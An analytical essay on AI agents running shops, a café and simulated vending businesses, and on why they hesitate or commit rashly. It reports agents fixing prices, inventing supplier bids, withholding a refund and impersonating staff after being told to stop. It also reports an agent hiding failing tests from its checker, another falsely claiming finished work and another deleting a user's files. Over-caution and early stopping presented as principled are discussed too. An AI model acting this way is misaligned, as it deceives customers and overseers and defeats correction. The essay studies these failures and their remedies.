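In its launch post, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, Andon Labs said it gave its agent Luna the shop to "do whatever it wanted with it". NDTV reports that Luna's choices included the opening hours. News Anyway describes oversight that mostly happens after Luna has acted. A monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company when Luna breaks a rule, and staff can then intervene over Slack. Petersson said the company would step in if a decision was illegal or unethical.

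Luna described somewhat narrower powers in its own post. It reported approving orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignment deals and staff schedule changes without human sign-off. It went to the Board about broken tools, missing capabilities and "strategic uncertainties", a term vague enough to cover almost any hard decision.

An agent's account of its own powers is weak evidence, especially since Moneywise reports that this agent has "routinely overpromised" and even lied. The two accounts may still be compatible, since an agent that is free to decide can also choose to ask. Luna's instructions, its requests to the Board and the Board's answers would settle the matter.

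The question makes little difference in the case of the late worker. Warning someone under an existing policy involves no strategic uncertainty and costs no money. Humans did review the dismissal, but that review can't explain the months before it, because staff had to raise the matter with Luna. However, a rule that a board must approve changes could explain why an agent never tries new opening hours. An agent that wrongly believes it needs permission will hold back just as much, so the wording of its instructions matters.

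### Seymour Cash

Anthropic tried a different arrangement in the second phase of Project Vend, which it described in December 2025. It appointed a second agent, which it named Seymour Cash, as chief executive to supervise Claudius, the agent that ran its office vending business. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, which are now out of date.

Seymour used a special tool to set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel where the two agents discussed strategy. In one message, Seymour announced that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no item could sell at a margin below 50 percent. In the same message, Seymour set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and reported revenue of $2,649.20 so far, but gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, about $64 too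 low.

After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. Seymour also refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but Anthropic reports that it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled over the same period.

The fall in discounts may therefore have saved nothing. Suppose Claudius used to give 100 discounts of $3 and 10 refunds of $15 a month. Cutting the discounts by 80 percent saves $240, while tripling the refunds costs another $300. Anthropic doesn't give the actual amounts. It thinks the business may have started to make money despite its chief executive.

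The business improved in this phase, and weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared, but Anthropic had also made several other changes. Claudius had newer models, better prompts, a customer database, a web browser and a tool for taking payment before placing an order, and it could always see what it had paid for its stock. Anthropic's staff had also begun to tire of pressing it for deals.

Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before replying to a request for a new product. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but its promises became more realistic. The delay was useful because it gave Claudius new information, while sending the same request to Seymour added a second opinion from a model with many of the same blind spots.

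Seymour's second opinion was little help when an engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a January price for a large quantity of onions. Seymour praised the idea and proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle the difference between the agreed price and the market price. Neither agent objected to this bet on the price of onions. Seymour cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

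The two agents also talked when there was nothing to decide. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that the agents had chatted all night and drifted to the subject of "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, they celebrated a session of 12 hours and 47 minutes. Each message prompted another, so the agents could exchange a large number of messages without ordering stock, changing a price or answering a customer.

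It isn't clear how much business the agents' rambling displaced. Few people buy snacks from an office fridge at night, and Anthropic doesn't report any orders missed because of it. The agents could have spent the time comparing suppliers or reviewing prices. More forceful prompting eventually stopped most of the rambling.

Another new agent, Clothius, worked out better. It designed and ordered custom merchandise, which left Claudius to sell food and drinks. Anthropic attributes part of Clothius's success to this clear division of roles. Clothius took over the merchandise decisions from Claudius, whereas Seymour reviewed decisions that Claudius had already considered.

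### When an agent should ask

An agent should escalate decisions it lacks the authority to make. In the second phase, for instance, Claudius had no access to a payment interface and had to go through a human for every purchase. If it asked promptly, a slow order isn't evidence that it was avoiding a decision.

If the agent has the authority, it should still ask when the other person's judgement is likely to improve the decision by more than the wait costs. Suppose an agent would get a certain kind of decision wrong 10 percent of the time, the owner would get it wrong 4 percent of the time, and each mistake costs $600. Asking the owner reduces the average cost of mistakes by $36 per decision. If answering takes $10 worth of the owner's time and each day of delay costs $10, asking is worthwhile as long as the answer comes within about two and a half days.

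A supervising agent answers in seconds, so the delay costs nothing. But if it makes most of the same mistakes as the first agent and is wrong 9 percent of the time, asking it saves only $6, before the cost of running it. When a mistake would cost $60, even the owner's better judgement is worth only $3.60, so the agent should decide alone.

This calculation includes only the business's losses. A wrongful dismissal also harms the worker, who had no say in whether an AI manager should decide. That harm is reason enough for an agent to refer dismissals to a human, even when it is confident. At Andon Market there was a further reason, because the human's company was the legal employer.

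Asking for a decision also works only if someone is available to answer. The Next Web reports that John Torous and Jill Noorily, of Beth Israel Deaconess's digital psychiatry division, tried to buy two mugs at Andon Market in June. Luna was offline, and the employee had no authority to accept any form of payment. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, some of which Luna never answered, and the mugs arrived broken. A rule letting staff take payment whenever Luna was unavailable would have avoided most of this.

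The agent also has to know who is in charge. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for that name, then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius seems to have confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive, and announced that Mihir had been elected. The project's overseers had to take back control and give the job to Seymour, as they had already planned. An agent that makes this mistake could escalate every important decision correctly and still get approval from someone who isn't in charge.

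Escalation becomes avoidance when the agent could decide and has no reason to expect a better answer from anyone else. Signs of this include asking again after a clear reply, passing on a problem without a recommendation, and mentioning the need for approval only after someone objects. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone, and Claudius replied, "This would need CEO approval anyway…" If Claudius knew it needed approval, it should have asked before making the offer.

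Luna's message proposing a verbal warning was a much better escalation. Luna gave a recommendation and a reason, and asked staff to correct it if they had information it lacked. They did, because Luna had no record of the earlier formal conversations. Luna should have sent staff a message like this after the third late arrival, without waiting for them to ask.

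## The opposite failing: committing too readily

Claudius had no authority to hire anyone when it offered a security job to an employee who had reported thefts. Agents running real businesses have made many errors like this, buying, promising or discounting something too quickly. These errors are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents generally hesitate.

### Gloves, napkins and canned tomatoes

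The baristas at the Stockholm café put the agent's strangest purchases on a shelf visible to customers and called it the Hall of Shame. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' list, which includes 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves, nine litres of coconut milk and industrial-sized bin bags. Mona, then running on Gemini, also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the café's fresh sandwiches.

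The gloves and napkins were probably small decisions. At an assumed ten cents each, 3,000 gloves cost $300, or about 1.4 percent of the café's starting budget. The gloves also don't spoil, and they will last five months if the staff use twenty a day. The eggs are a clearer waste, because nobody could cook them.

The needless supplies that Landymore blames for the loss of more than three quarters of the budget look far too cheap to account for over $16,000. PYMNTS reports that one of Mona's first tasks was to meet the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. If that money came out of the budget, it explains most of the spending.

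Mona also ordered too late. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it missed the deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. According to PYMNTS, it missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and then paid for expensive emergency deliveries. It also placed ten orders with one supplier of disposables in 48 hours, wasting $106 in delivery fees. Some of the rushed purchases were a result of delay, because Mona had to buy in a hurry after missing a deadline.

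Mona often tried to undo its mistakes by sending suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY". That may have saved the café money, but it took up the suppliers' time. Willison objects that these people never agreed to take part in the experiment, and wants a human to check any outgoing action that affects others.

The agent also gave discounts readily. In response to unsolicited emails, it accepted a 99 percent discount and took on the costs of events. Its instructions were to be "friendly and easygoing" as well as profitable, which may have encouraged this.

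Luna's ordering errors in San Francisco were milder. The Bloomberg report *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, carried by Accounting Today, says Luna bought too many types of scented candle, though its creators thought it managed inventory fairly well. Luna also decided on a whim not to staff the shop as planned for a busy weekend, then changed course after talking to the team.

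### Cubes below cost

Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in the shop's net worth to a large purchase of metal cubes that Claudius then sold at a loss. An employee had jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost.

Customers also talked the agent into giving out discount codes, and it let many others use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away some goods, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. Anthropic's employees got 25 percent off, although they made up about 99 percent of the customers. An item priced a third above cost sells at cost after a 25 percent discount, so the policy could wipe out an ordinary margin on almost every sale.

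When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius praised the point and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It had agreed with both the people who wanted discounts and the employee who questioned them, so its pricing seemed to depend on who had written to it last.

### Price-fixing and false claims

Agents in Vending-Bench have to finish with as much money as possible, and some have acted much more forcefully, cheating suppliers, customers and rivals in pursuit of that goal.

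According to Inc., Claude Opus 4.6 ended its simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 with about $8,017, 46 percent more than Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs found that the model took "concerning actions" more often than earlier models. For example, it offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay. Claude World, an unofficial site, reports that it won a 40 percent price cut by telling a supplier it was a loyal customer that bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you". In fact, it had ordered from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier.

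In Vending-Bench Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited all three competitors into a price-fixing cartel. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3. The agent also directed competitors to expensive suppliers, denied it months later, and sold chocolate bars at a considerable markup to rivals desperate for stock.

Later models have behaved similarly. TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes and broke 11 pricing truces, while the GPT model in the same tests broke two and Kimi broke one. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), that GPT model, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

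All this shows initiative, but it is weak evidence of a willingness to risk money. An agent that fixes prices could still be too timid to buy a second machine. Proposing a cartel takes only an email, and refusing refunds protects cash. Claude Fable 5 reasoned about one cartel proposal that "the worst case is he ignores the proposal", which may be accurate in a simulation where price fixing isn't prosecuted.

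In a real business, price-fixing could bring criminal charges, so the same proposal would be a very large gamble. It is uncertain whether a model would propose it there. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 often excused its conduct by noting that it was in a simulation. However, Mona, running on Gemini, broke rules in real life. PYMNTS reports that it emailed Stockholm's alcohol licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After being told to stop, it used a different colleague's name.

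### Who proposed what

The cases look less alike once we sort them by how much they put at stake, whether the agent could undo them and who suggested them:

| Action | At stake | Reversible? | Who proposed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mona's gloves and napkins | A few hundred dollars, by estimate | Partly, since the café can use them up | Agent |
| Mona's ten orders in 48 hours | $106 in delivery fees | No | Agent |
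| Mona's sale of 300 coffee vouchers | 300 coffees, for $952 in advance | No | Customer |
| Claudius's metal cubes | The shop's steepest loss | No | Customers |
| Claudius's discount codes | Little each time | Yes, for later sales | Customers |
| Luna's wage offer, raised from $21 to $24 an hour | About $6,200 a year for a full-time job | Hardly | Applicant |
| Luna's cut in weekend staffing | Part of a weekend's sales | Yes, and Luna reversed it | Agent |
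| Luna's hiring | About $50,000 a year for each full-time job at $24 an hour | Difficult | Agent, as part of opening the shop |
| Cartels in Vending-Bench | One email | Yes, in the simulation | Usually an agent |

In the real businesses, the agents' unprompted mistakes mostly cost little. The cubes, which customers had asked for, did the most damage to Claudius's shop. Agreeing to a customer's proposal isn't always wrong, though. The vouchers brought in $952 before the café had served any of the prepaid coffees.

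### Do agents agree readily but seldom initiate?

Perhaps agents agree to whatever someone proposes but seldom start a large change themselves. This would explain many of the rash decisions and many of the hesitant ones. Claudius would give discounts because people ask for them, Luna would approve every request for time off, and the café would keep its opening hours because nobody proposes new ones.

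Agents do refuse some requests. Before the Fortune conference, an editor used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff and presented a request as officially approved. Andon Labs' agent Vendo rejected it, Fortune reports. Vendo also refused when a staff member asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a human. Even Claudius, which ran on a much older model, turned down orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

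A narrower claim, that agents agree to friendly requests that look harmless, fits better, but Claudius passed up the Irn-Bru sale and ignored a customer's advice about its Coke Zero price. Its reply about the Irn-Bru was polite and committed it to nothing. A model trained to be agreeable may sound willing more readily than it changes what it does, so a fair test would have to count only actions, not encouraging replies.

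Luna's opening of the shop is the most obvious evidence against the claim that agents seldom initiate. Luna chose the shop's concept, hired the staff and commissioned a mural, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026). Mona was just as active. When Andon Labs sent it the café's lease, it drew up a prioritized task list and posted job advertisements within days. It also rejected applicants it thought underqualified for specialty coffee. Nobody had to suggest these large decisions one by one.

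But an agent that has to open a shop in an empty room can't avoid choosing goods and finding staff. Luna made those choices, but its assignment forced it to. The hypothesis is more plausible for a business that is already open, where the agent can carry on indefinitely without changing anything important. An employee, Felix Johnson, helped start the programme in which Luna let local artists show their paintings in the shop. Claudius's pre-order service was also an employee's idea.

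There are also exceptions after opening. Luna's weekend staffing cut was its own idea, and so, as far as we know, was the café's decision to stop selling fresh food. Both decisions scaled back the business. In *CEO-Bench*, agents spent until they went bankrupt, without a customer or colleague encouraging them, and Fable 5 kept changing its strategy until late in its best run.

The cartels test the hypothesis more cleanly, because every agent could write to the others and the emails show who wrote first. Andon Labs ran Fable 5 against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five Arena runs. Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations but never sent one, and GPT-5.5 never accepted any. The hypothesis therefore describes Opus 4.8 well and the other two badly.

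Even for Opus 4.8 the result is uncertain, because a model that would have proposed a cartel never gets the chance if Fable 5 proposes one first. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. Andon Labs says this doesn't fully explain the difference, since Fable 5's rate of coordination emails was more than double Opus 4.8's after adjusting for total volume.

Andon Labs then ran 24 more trials in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in ten. The difference is probably real, given the Arena results, but the trials alone don't establish it.

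The stories from the real businesses are also a biased sample. A customer who talks an agent into giving away a tungsten cube is likely to tell people, and the agreement is recorded on Slack. If an agent never thinks of moving its shop into a better line of goods, there is no message to find and no story for anyone to tell. Testing the hypothesis properly would require counting the offers an agent refused as well as those it accepted, and looking for large changes to the business in records that weren't chosen for their entertainment value.

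### What the café's change of model shows

After GPT-5.5 replaced Gemini, the café's agent was harder to manipulate but also refused more requests, including the influencer's for something free. This one case doesn't prove that an agent can avoid rashness only by becoming too cautious.

Kajetan Grzelczak, one of the baristas, said in June that the earlier agent had been more flexible and would consider an idea without pushing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The newer agent double-checked the stock down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. On the day of the visit, the agent hadn't ordered any buns, and most of the menu was unavailable. When Grzelczak asked for a proper sandwich fridge, it looked up the price and bought a cheaper cold plate.

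An agent can become stricter without becoming a better judge. Suppose the café receives 100 offers, of which 20 are worth taking. A lenient agent accepts 18 of the good offers and 40 of the 80 bad ones, while a strict agent accepts 10 good ones and 8 bad ones. Psychologists measure how well someone tells good cases from bad with

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of good offers accepted, *F* is the share of bad offers accepted, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the lenient agent, *d′* is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. For the strict one, it is 0 − (−1.28), which is also 1.28. They judge offers equally well, and the strict agent simply demands more before it says yes.

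If each bad offer accepted costs $20, the strict agent earns more as long as a good offer is worth less than $80. Above that, the lenient agent earns more despite accepting more bad offers. An agent with better judgement, which accepts 18 good offers and only 8 bad ones (*d′* = 2.56), does better than both. If an agent's judgement stays the same, making it stricter means it accepts fewer bad offers but misses more good ones, while better judgement can reduce both errors.

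The café's record can't show whether GPT-5.5 was stricter or a better judge, because it consists of isolated anecdotes. The simulations suggest that restraint doesn't always cost money. In Andon Labs' Arena runs, GPT-5.5 refused to join any cartel and still finished ahead of Fable 5, which had started them all. But The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* reports that Opus 4.7 earned more than GPT-5.5 in the vending simulation, partly through "ruthless" tactics that GPT-5.5 didn't use. GPT-5.5 isn't cautious everywhere, since it went bankrupt in two of its three *CEO-Bench* runs.

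Petersson's warning that Gemini ran the café during the opening publicity applies to offers as well as sales. Newspaper coverage brings in people who want to test the agent, pitch an event or see what they can get for free. Gemini may have accepted more bad offers because it received more of them. The extra visitors also made its over-ordering more reasonable.

The two models also took over very different businesses. Gemini had to stock an empty café and guess how much it would need. GPT-5.5 inherited thousands of gloves and napkins, so even a reckless agent would have had little reason to buy more.

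GPT-5.5 also had much less money. By the June visit, the café's balance had fallen from 300,000 kronor to 18,486, about 6 percent of what it started with. With so little left, the café should refuse some bets it could have afforded in April, and buying the cheaper cold plate looks like ordinary thrift. It is also hard to tell which model made some of the mistakes. Nextgov/FCW mentions a 150-person event that Mona booked without telling the staff and a 5 a.m. delivery to a locked café, but PYMNTS had already reported a 5 a.m. delivery in May, when Gemini was in charge.

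Andon Labs could compare the models fairly by giving both the emails that Gemini received in its first weeks, with the same cash and stock. It has already replayed the dismissal at Andon Market in a similar way.

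## Competing explanations, and what each predicts

GPT-5.5 may have refused the influencer at the café because of how OpenAI trained it. The café was also nearly out of money, and perhaps nothing had prompted the agent to look for ways to bring in customers. Most of the hesitation in these businesses has several plausible causes, and each needs a different remedy. For example, a better memory won't help an agent that remembers a problem but doesn't act on it.

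### Lost memory

When the context window fills up, some harnesses drop the oldest messages. Others automatically summarise the conversation when it nears a set length, a method described in Anthropic's *Compaction*. The agent then works from the summary, so it loses any plan or rule the summary leaves out, unless it saved a copy elsewhere.

These summaries can be very short. LangWatch, which sells software to developers of AI agents, found that the median summary in coding sessions was 0.8 percent as long as the text it replaced. At that rate, the 69,000 tokens of context in Vending-Bench 2 would shrink to about 550, or roughly 400 words. A shop's harness may keep more, but 400 words leaves little room for stock levels, suppliers, staff and unfinished plans.

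The best evidence that lost memory hurts a business comes from Claude Opus 4.8's poor results in Vending-Bench 2. Andon Labs tested the model at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much a model thinks before it acts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, the report that the company published on its tests of the model, gives the final balances:

| | Max effort | High effort |
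| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |

More thinking helped Opus 4.7 and hurt Opus 4.8. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8's long reasoning pushed its own records out of the context window. At Max effort, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as it did at High, or as Opus 4.7 did at Max. The harness also compacted the model's history more than twice as often.

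We can use the balances to estimate how much memory loss mattered. At Max effort, Opus 4.8 finished $7,945 behind Opus 4.7. Lowering its effort to High cut its token use to about the same level as Opus 4.7's and raised its balance by $2,795, or 35 percent of the gap. But the lower setting also removed the benefit of extra thinking, which had added almost $3,000 to Opus 4.7's balance. If Opus 4.8 would have benefited as much, memory loss accounts for nearly three quarters of the gap. Balances vary between runs, so the true share could be below 35 percent or above three quarters.

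Forgetting may not explain the café's opening hours, though, because there is no sign that its agent had ever considered changing them. Memory can also keep an agent cautious. In *CEO-Bench*, Opus 4.7 repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should spend less and wait, which helped to keep it passive.

Writing more notes may not help. Opus 4.8 rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and built up a dozen overlapping notes, with names such as "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE". An agent that updates one of these and later reads the other will act on old information.

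A better remedy would be a harness that keeps a single record of rules, promises and unfinished decisions and shows it to the agent at every step. If lost memory is the main cause of delays, most of them should disappear. Anthropic gave Claudius better records but changed several other things in the same phase. At Andon Market, restoring the forgotten handbook led Luna to recommend only a verbal warning.

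### A loop with no agenda

What an agent considers depends largely on what the harness shows it. In a shop, that is mostly messages, such as a refund request, news that a worker is ill, or a delivery notice. The agent gets no message when the shop keeps the same expensive wholesaler for another month, and the money it could have saved elsewhere doesn't appear in the accounts, so waiting seems to cost nothing.

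Luna's behaviour fits this explanation. It did nothing about the late worker for months, then made a recommendation once staff raised the matter. In *CEO-Bench*, changing the harness made the same models much less active. Agents also respond to costs they can see, since those in Soltes and Jung's simulation thought less when they had to pay for their tokens.

An agent can have plenty of time to think and still decide to wait. CEO-Bench allows unlimited turns in each simulated week, yet Opus 4.7 kept choosing to protect its cash. Some of the other 15 models behaved very differently in the same harness. A visible cost isn't always enough to make an agent act on time either. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times, even though it then had to pay for emergency deliveries.

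Anthropic gave Claudius a tool for setting reminders, which can help with decisions the agent has already noticed. To catch the others, the harness could present a weekly list of open decisions that also includes standing questions, such as whether there is a cheaper supplier, whether other opening hours would bring in more customers, and whether any employee needs a warning. For each decision it postpones, the agent would have to write down what it is waiting for, when it expects the answer and what each day of waiting costs. For example, if another wholesaler charges ten cents less for a can of cola and the shop sells 40 cans a day, the delay costs $4 a day, or $360 over 90 days.

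An agent could also learn to fill in the list without deciding anything. In one case Anthropic describes, a second model checked Opus 4.8's coding work and told it to continue as long as tests were failing. The checker could read only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. Opus 4.8 concluded that the checker was wrong and produced a large volume of clean output to push the word "failed" out of the checker's view. Anthropic saw such behaviour very rarely, but it is a good reason to check what the agent did in the shop as well as what it wrote on the list.

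Vending-Bench, CEO-Bench and Project Vend don't test such a list directly. CEO-Bench makes agents forecast their cash every week, but it doesn't compare them with agents that make no forecast. Seymour Cash's targets for Claudius were no substitute, because the agent can't tell from a target of 100 sales a week which decision it has been neglecting. A proper test would run the same shop four times, giving the agent the list, the daily cost of each delay, both, or neither.

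### Training to please, to be careful and to resist tricks

Developers train a model to be a good assistant, which includes pleasing the user, avoiding harm and resisting manipulation. In a shop, these habits can lead the agent to approve time off that leaves the shop closed, ask the owner about an order it could place itself, or treat a harmless offer as a trick.

Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems came from training to be helpful, which led it to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Petersson guesses that GPT-5.5 refused the influencer because OpenAI had trained it heavily against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into breaking its rules. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes from an experiment. More direct evidence comes from a study by Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, which found that training an older model on harmless, helpful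 and honest answers made it less willing to take financial risks.

People who tried Opus 4.8 before release also complained of "excessive hesitation and early stopping", according to Anthropic. The model often paused to ask unnecessary questions and sometimes told users to go to bed. Anthropic also had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, compare a draft of the system card with internal discussions. According to the resulting review, the draft could be more explicit about Opus 4.8's habit of stopping early and presenting this as a principled limitation.

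Anthropic cautions that some of the users' complaints don't match its measurements. In its automated tests, Opus 4.8 was less prone than Opus 4.7 to refuse harmless requests. It did become more reluctant to answer factual questions, though. It gave the fewest wrong answers of the six models tested, mainly because it declined to answer more often. When Anthropic subtracted wrong answers from right ones, Opus 4.8 scored about the same as Opus 4.7, so it seems to have become stricter about when to answer but not more knowledgeable.

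This explanation can be made to fit almost anything the agent does. If the agent says yes, it is being agreeable. If it says no, it is resisting manipulation, and if it asks a question, it is being careful. The explanation is useful only if it predicts in advance which of these the agent will do. For example, a model that is reluctant to disappoint people should tolerate a late worker for longer than a wholesaler whose automated deliveries are just as late and costly. Giving the same agent both cases would test this. Agreeableness also doesn't explain why the café never tried other opening hours, since doing so would have offended no one.

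Developers are aware that caution can be harmful. Anthropic tests whether models recognise this, and Opus 4.8 did at least as well as the other Claude models tested. But another Claude model graded the answers, and the conversations were artificial.

The easiest remedy is a better prompt, which Anthropic says helped curb Claudius's unwise discounts. Where the agent is repeatedly too lenient, the harness could enforce a rule, such as blocking approval of time off until someone else has agreed to cover the shift. Making the model stricter in general is riskier because it could also turn down good offers.

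Strictness is sometimes right. Gemini once played a song associated with Nazi marches on its radio station. Andon Labs copied the station's records into a simulation and gave several models the same request 25 times each. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 always refused, while Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90 percent of the time. Since the circumstances were the same for every model, training is the most likely reason for the difference. A good remedy would let GPT-5.5 accept the influencer's offer without making it any more likely to play the song.

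### The business training that Anthropic removed

The system card confirms Petersson's account of why Opus 4.8 did worse in Vending-Bench 2. Anthropic says it trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents, but removed this training for Opus 4.8 after discovering that it had unintentionally contributed to dishonesty and other bad behaviour. According to the company, Opus 4.8 did less well in business because it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse. The card doesn't mention delay or excessive caution.

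Andon Labs saw the same weaknesses. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a supplier's "membership". Opus 4.7 negotiated prices about half as high as those Opus 4.8 accepted.

Andon Labs also found that Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty. This looks much more like passivity, but it is evidence of passivity only if the agent had enough money to fill the machine, and the other two problems could have left it short. An agent with $600 can buy 600 cans at $1 each but only 300 at $2, and none if it has sent its money to a fraudster. The price of Coke in the competitive version of the test is a better example, because the agent could have tried a lower price without spending anything. Opus 4.8 charged well above its rivals and refused to lower the price even after sales stopped, reasoning that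 this was "premium positioning".

Opus 4.8 was worse than Opus 4.7 at running a business but did better on nearly all of Anthropic's tests, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the decline. It had even improved at business tasks that someone assigned to it. On AutomationBench, where an agent receives one instruction and has to complete a task using a simulated company's software, Opus 4.8 scored 15.5 percent, up from 9.9 percent for Opus 4.7.

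The results of *CEO-Bench* count strongly against the idea that missing business training causes passivity. In that simulation, Opus 4.7, which had the training, was cautious and finished its best run with $70,620, while Opus 4.8, which didn't have it, finished its best run with $2.4 million. Perhaps the training taught Opus 4.7 to bargain and recognise fraud, but not to invest. Bargaining and recognising fraud matter less in CEO-Bench, where most customers follow fixed rules and can't be talked into a purchase.

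The obvious remedy is to restore the training without the dishonesty, and Anthropic said in May that it was working on this. In July, Claude Opus 5 achieved the record balance in Andon Labs' vending simulation, but TechRepublic reports that it fabricated supplier bids. A return to the old training could explain this mix of profit and deception, but a stronger model could also behave this way without it. Deception doesn't always come with high profits. According to Andon Labs, Fable 5 partly returned to the misconduct of the earlier models but earned much less than Opus 4.7.

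Only a developer can test this explanation properly. It would have to run two copies of a model, differing only in their business training, in the same simulation. If the trained copy earned more but left hard decisions open for just as long, the training would have improved its deals without reducing delay.

### A preference for inaction

People often judge harm they cause by acting more severely than equal harm they allow by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found that many people were unwilling to vaccinate a child when the vaccine could cause death, even if the disease was more dangerous. A shop manager with this bias might keep a bad supplier because a bad replacement would feel like the manager's own fault. An agent could make the same choice without any such feeling if training had given it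 a similar tendency.

Language models show omission bias in moral dilemmas. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did when the choice was between following a moral rule and producing the better overall result, and did so again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question. Comparing models before and after chatbot training suggested that this training produced both biases.

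These results probably don't apply to most business decisions. The dilemmas usually involve hurting someone or breaking a rule to help others, while changing a café's opening hours does neither. The studies also give the model its options, whereas an agent running a shop may never think of the alternative. And a tendency to answer "no" doesn't always favour inaction. If the owner asks whether the café should keep its current hours, "no" means changing them. The findings are most relevant to dismissals, where the manager has to hurt a particular person for the good of the business. But they cover what models from 2024 advised, so they are weak evidence about how a current agent would treat a worker who turns up late.

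Agents also act drastically at times. Nolan (2026) reports in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* that an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol deleted almost all the files on the investor Matt Shumer's computer, though he had given it fewer safety restrictions than normal. Even Opus 4.7's caution in CEO-Bench may have been an attempt to avoid losing money rather than a preference for inaction, since cutting a budget is an action.

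An experiment could distinguish a preference for inaction from too much caution about spending cash. Suppose a shop pays $200 a month for a storage unit that saves it $230 a month in delivery fees. Some agents learn that the contract will continue unless they cancel it, and others that it will end unless they renew it. Keeping the unit is right in both cases. An agent that prefers inaction will keep it in the first case and lose it in the second, while an agent too protective of its cash will give it up in both.

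If agents do prefer inaction, the owner could make existing arrangements expire, so that doing nothing no longer preserves them. For example, the shop's opening hours and supplier contracts could lapse every 90 days unless the agent renewed them and gave a reason. This would be risky for anything the shop can't do without, such as its electricity. None of CEO-Bench's published experiments tests this remedy.

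### Laziness and avoided decisions

In 2026, users complained that advanced models had become lazy. Nolan describes a case relayed by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in which a user gave Claude Code 80 files and told it to examine every one and fix what it could. It reported finishing all 80 but had opened only 11.

A much larger body of evidence comes from Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, who published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions in April. She concluded that the tool no longer thought deeply, avoided responsibility and chose the easiest or fastest action over the best one. Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. If that is right, much of this behavior came from the product's settings, and a developer could correct it without training a new model.

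Efforts to cut costs may also lead models to do less work. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon who works on agents, told Nolan that human reviewers used to reward long answers because they looked thorough. Long answers are expensive, so developers then pushed models to be brief, and some began to do less than the user had asked for. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, also blames training that limits how much computing a model uses.

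Skipping work and avoiding a decision are different failures. The user with 80 files had already decided what to do, and the agent failed to do it and then gave a false report. Luna left a decision open even though warning the late worker would have taken one message. An agent can also work hard while avoiding a choice, as Opus 4.8 may have done when it rewrote its strategy document 100 times.

Anthropic's tests also suggest that these are different problems. In one test, a model had to trace a value through several misleading code files, where a lazy reader would get the wrong answer. Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model to get every answer right, while Opus 4.7 failed 25 percent of the time. Yet Opus 4.8 was the one that left its vending machine mostly empty. The code test was short, so it doesn't show that Opus 4.8 would be as thorough over a simulated year.

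The two failings can still overlap. An agent that skips the search for other wholesalers will never have to choose between them. If laziness is the cause, delays should be longest for decisions that need the most research. If the agent is avoiding the choice itself, it will also put off serious decisions that need no research.

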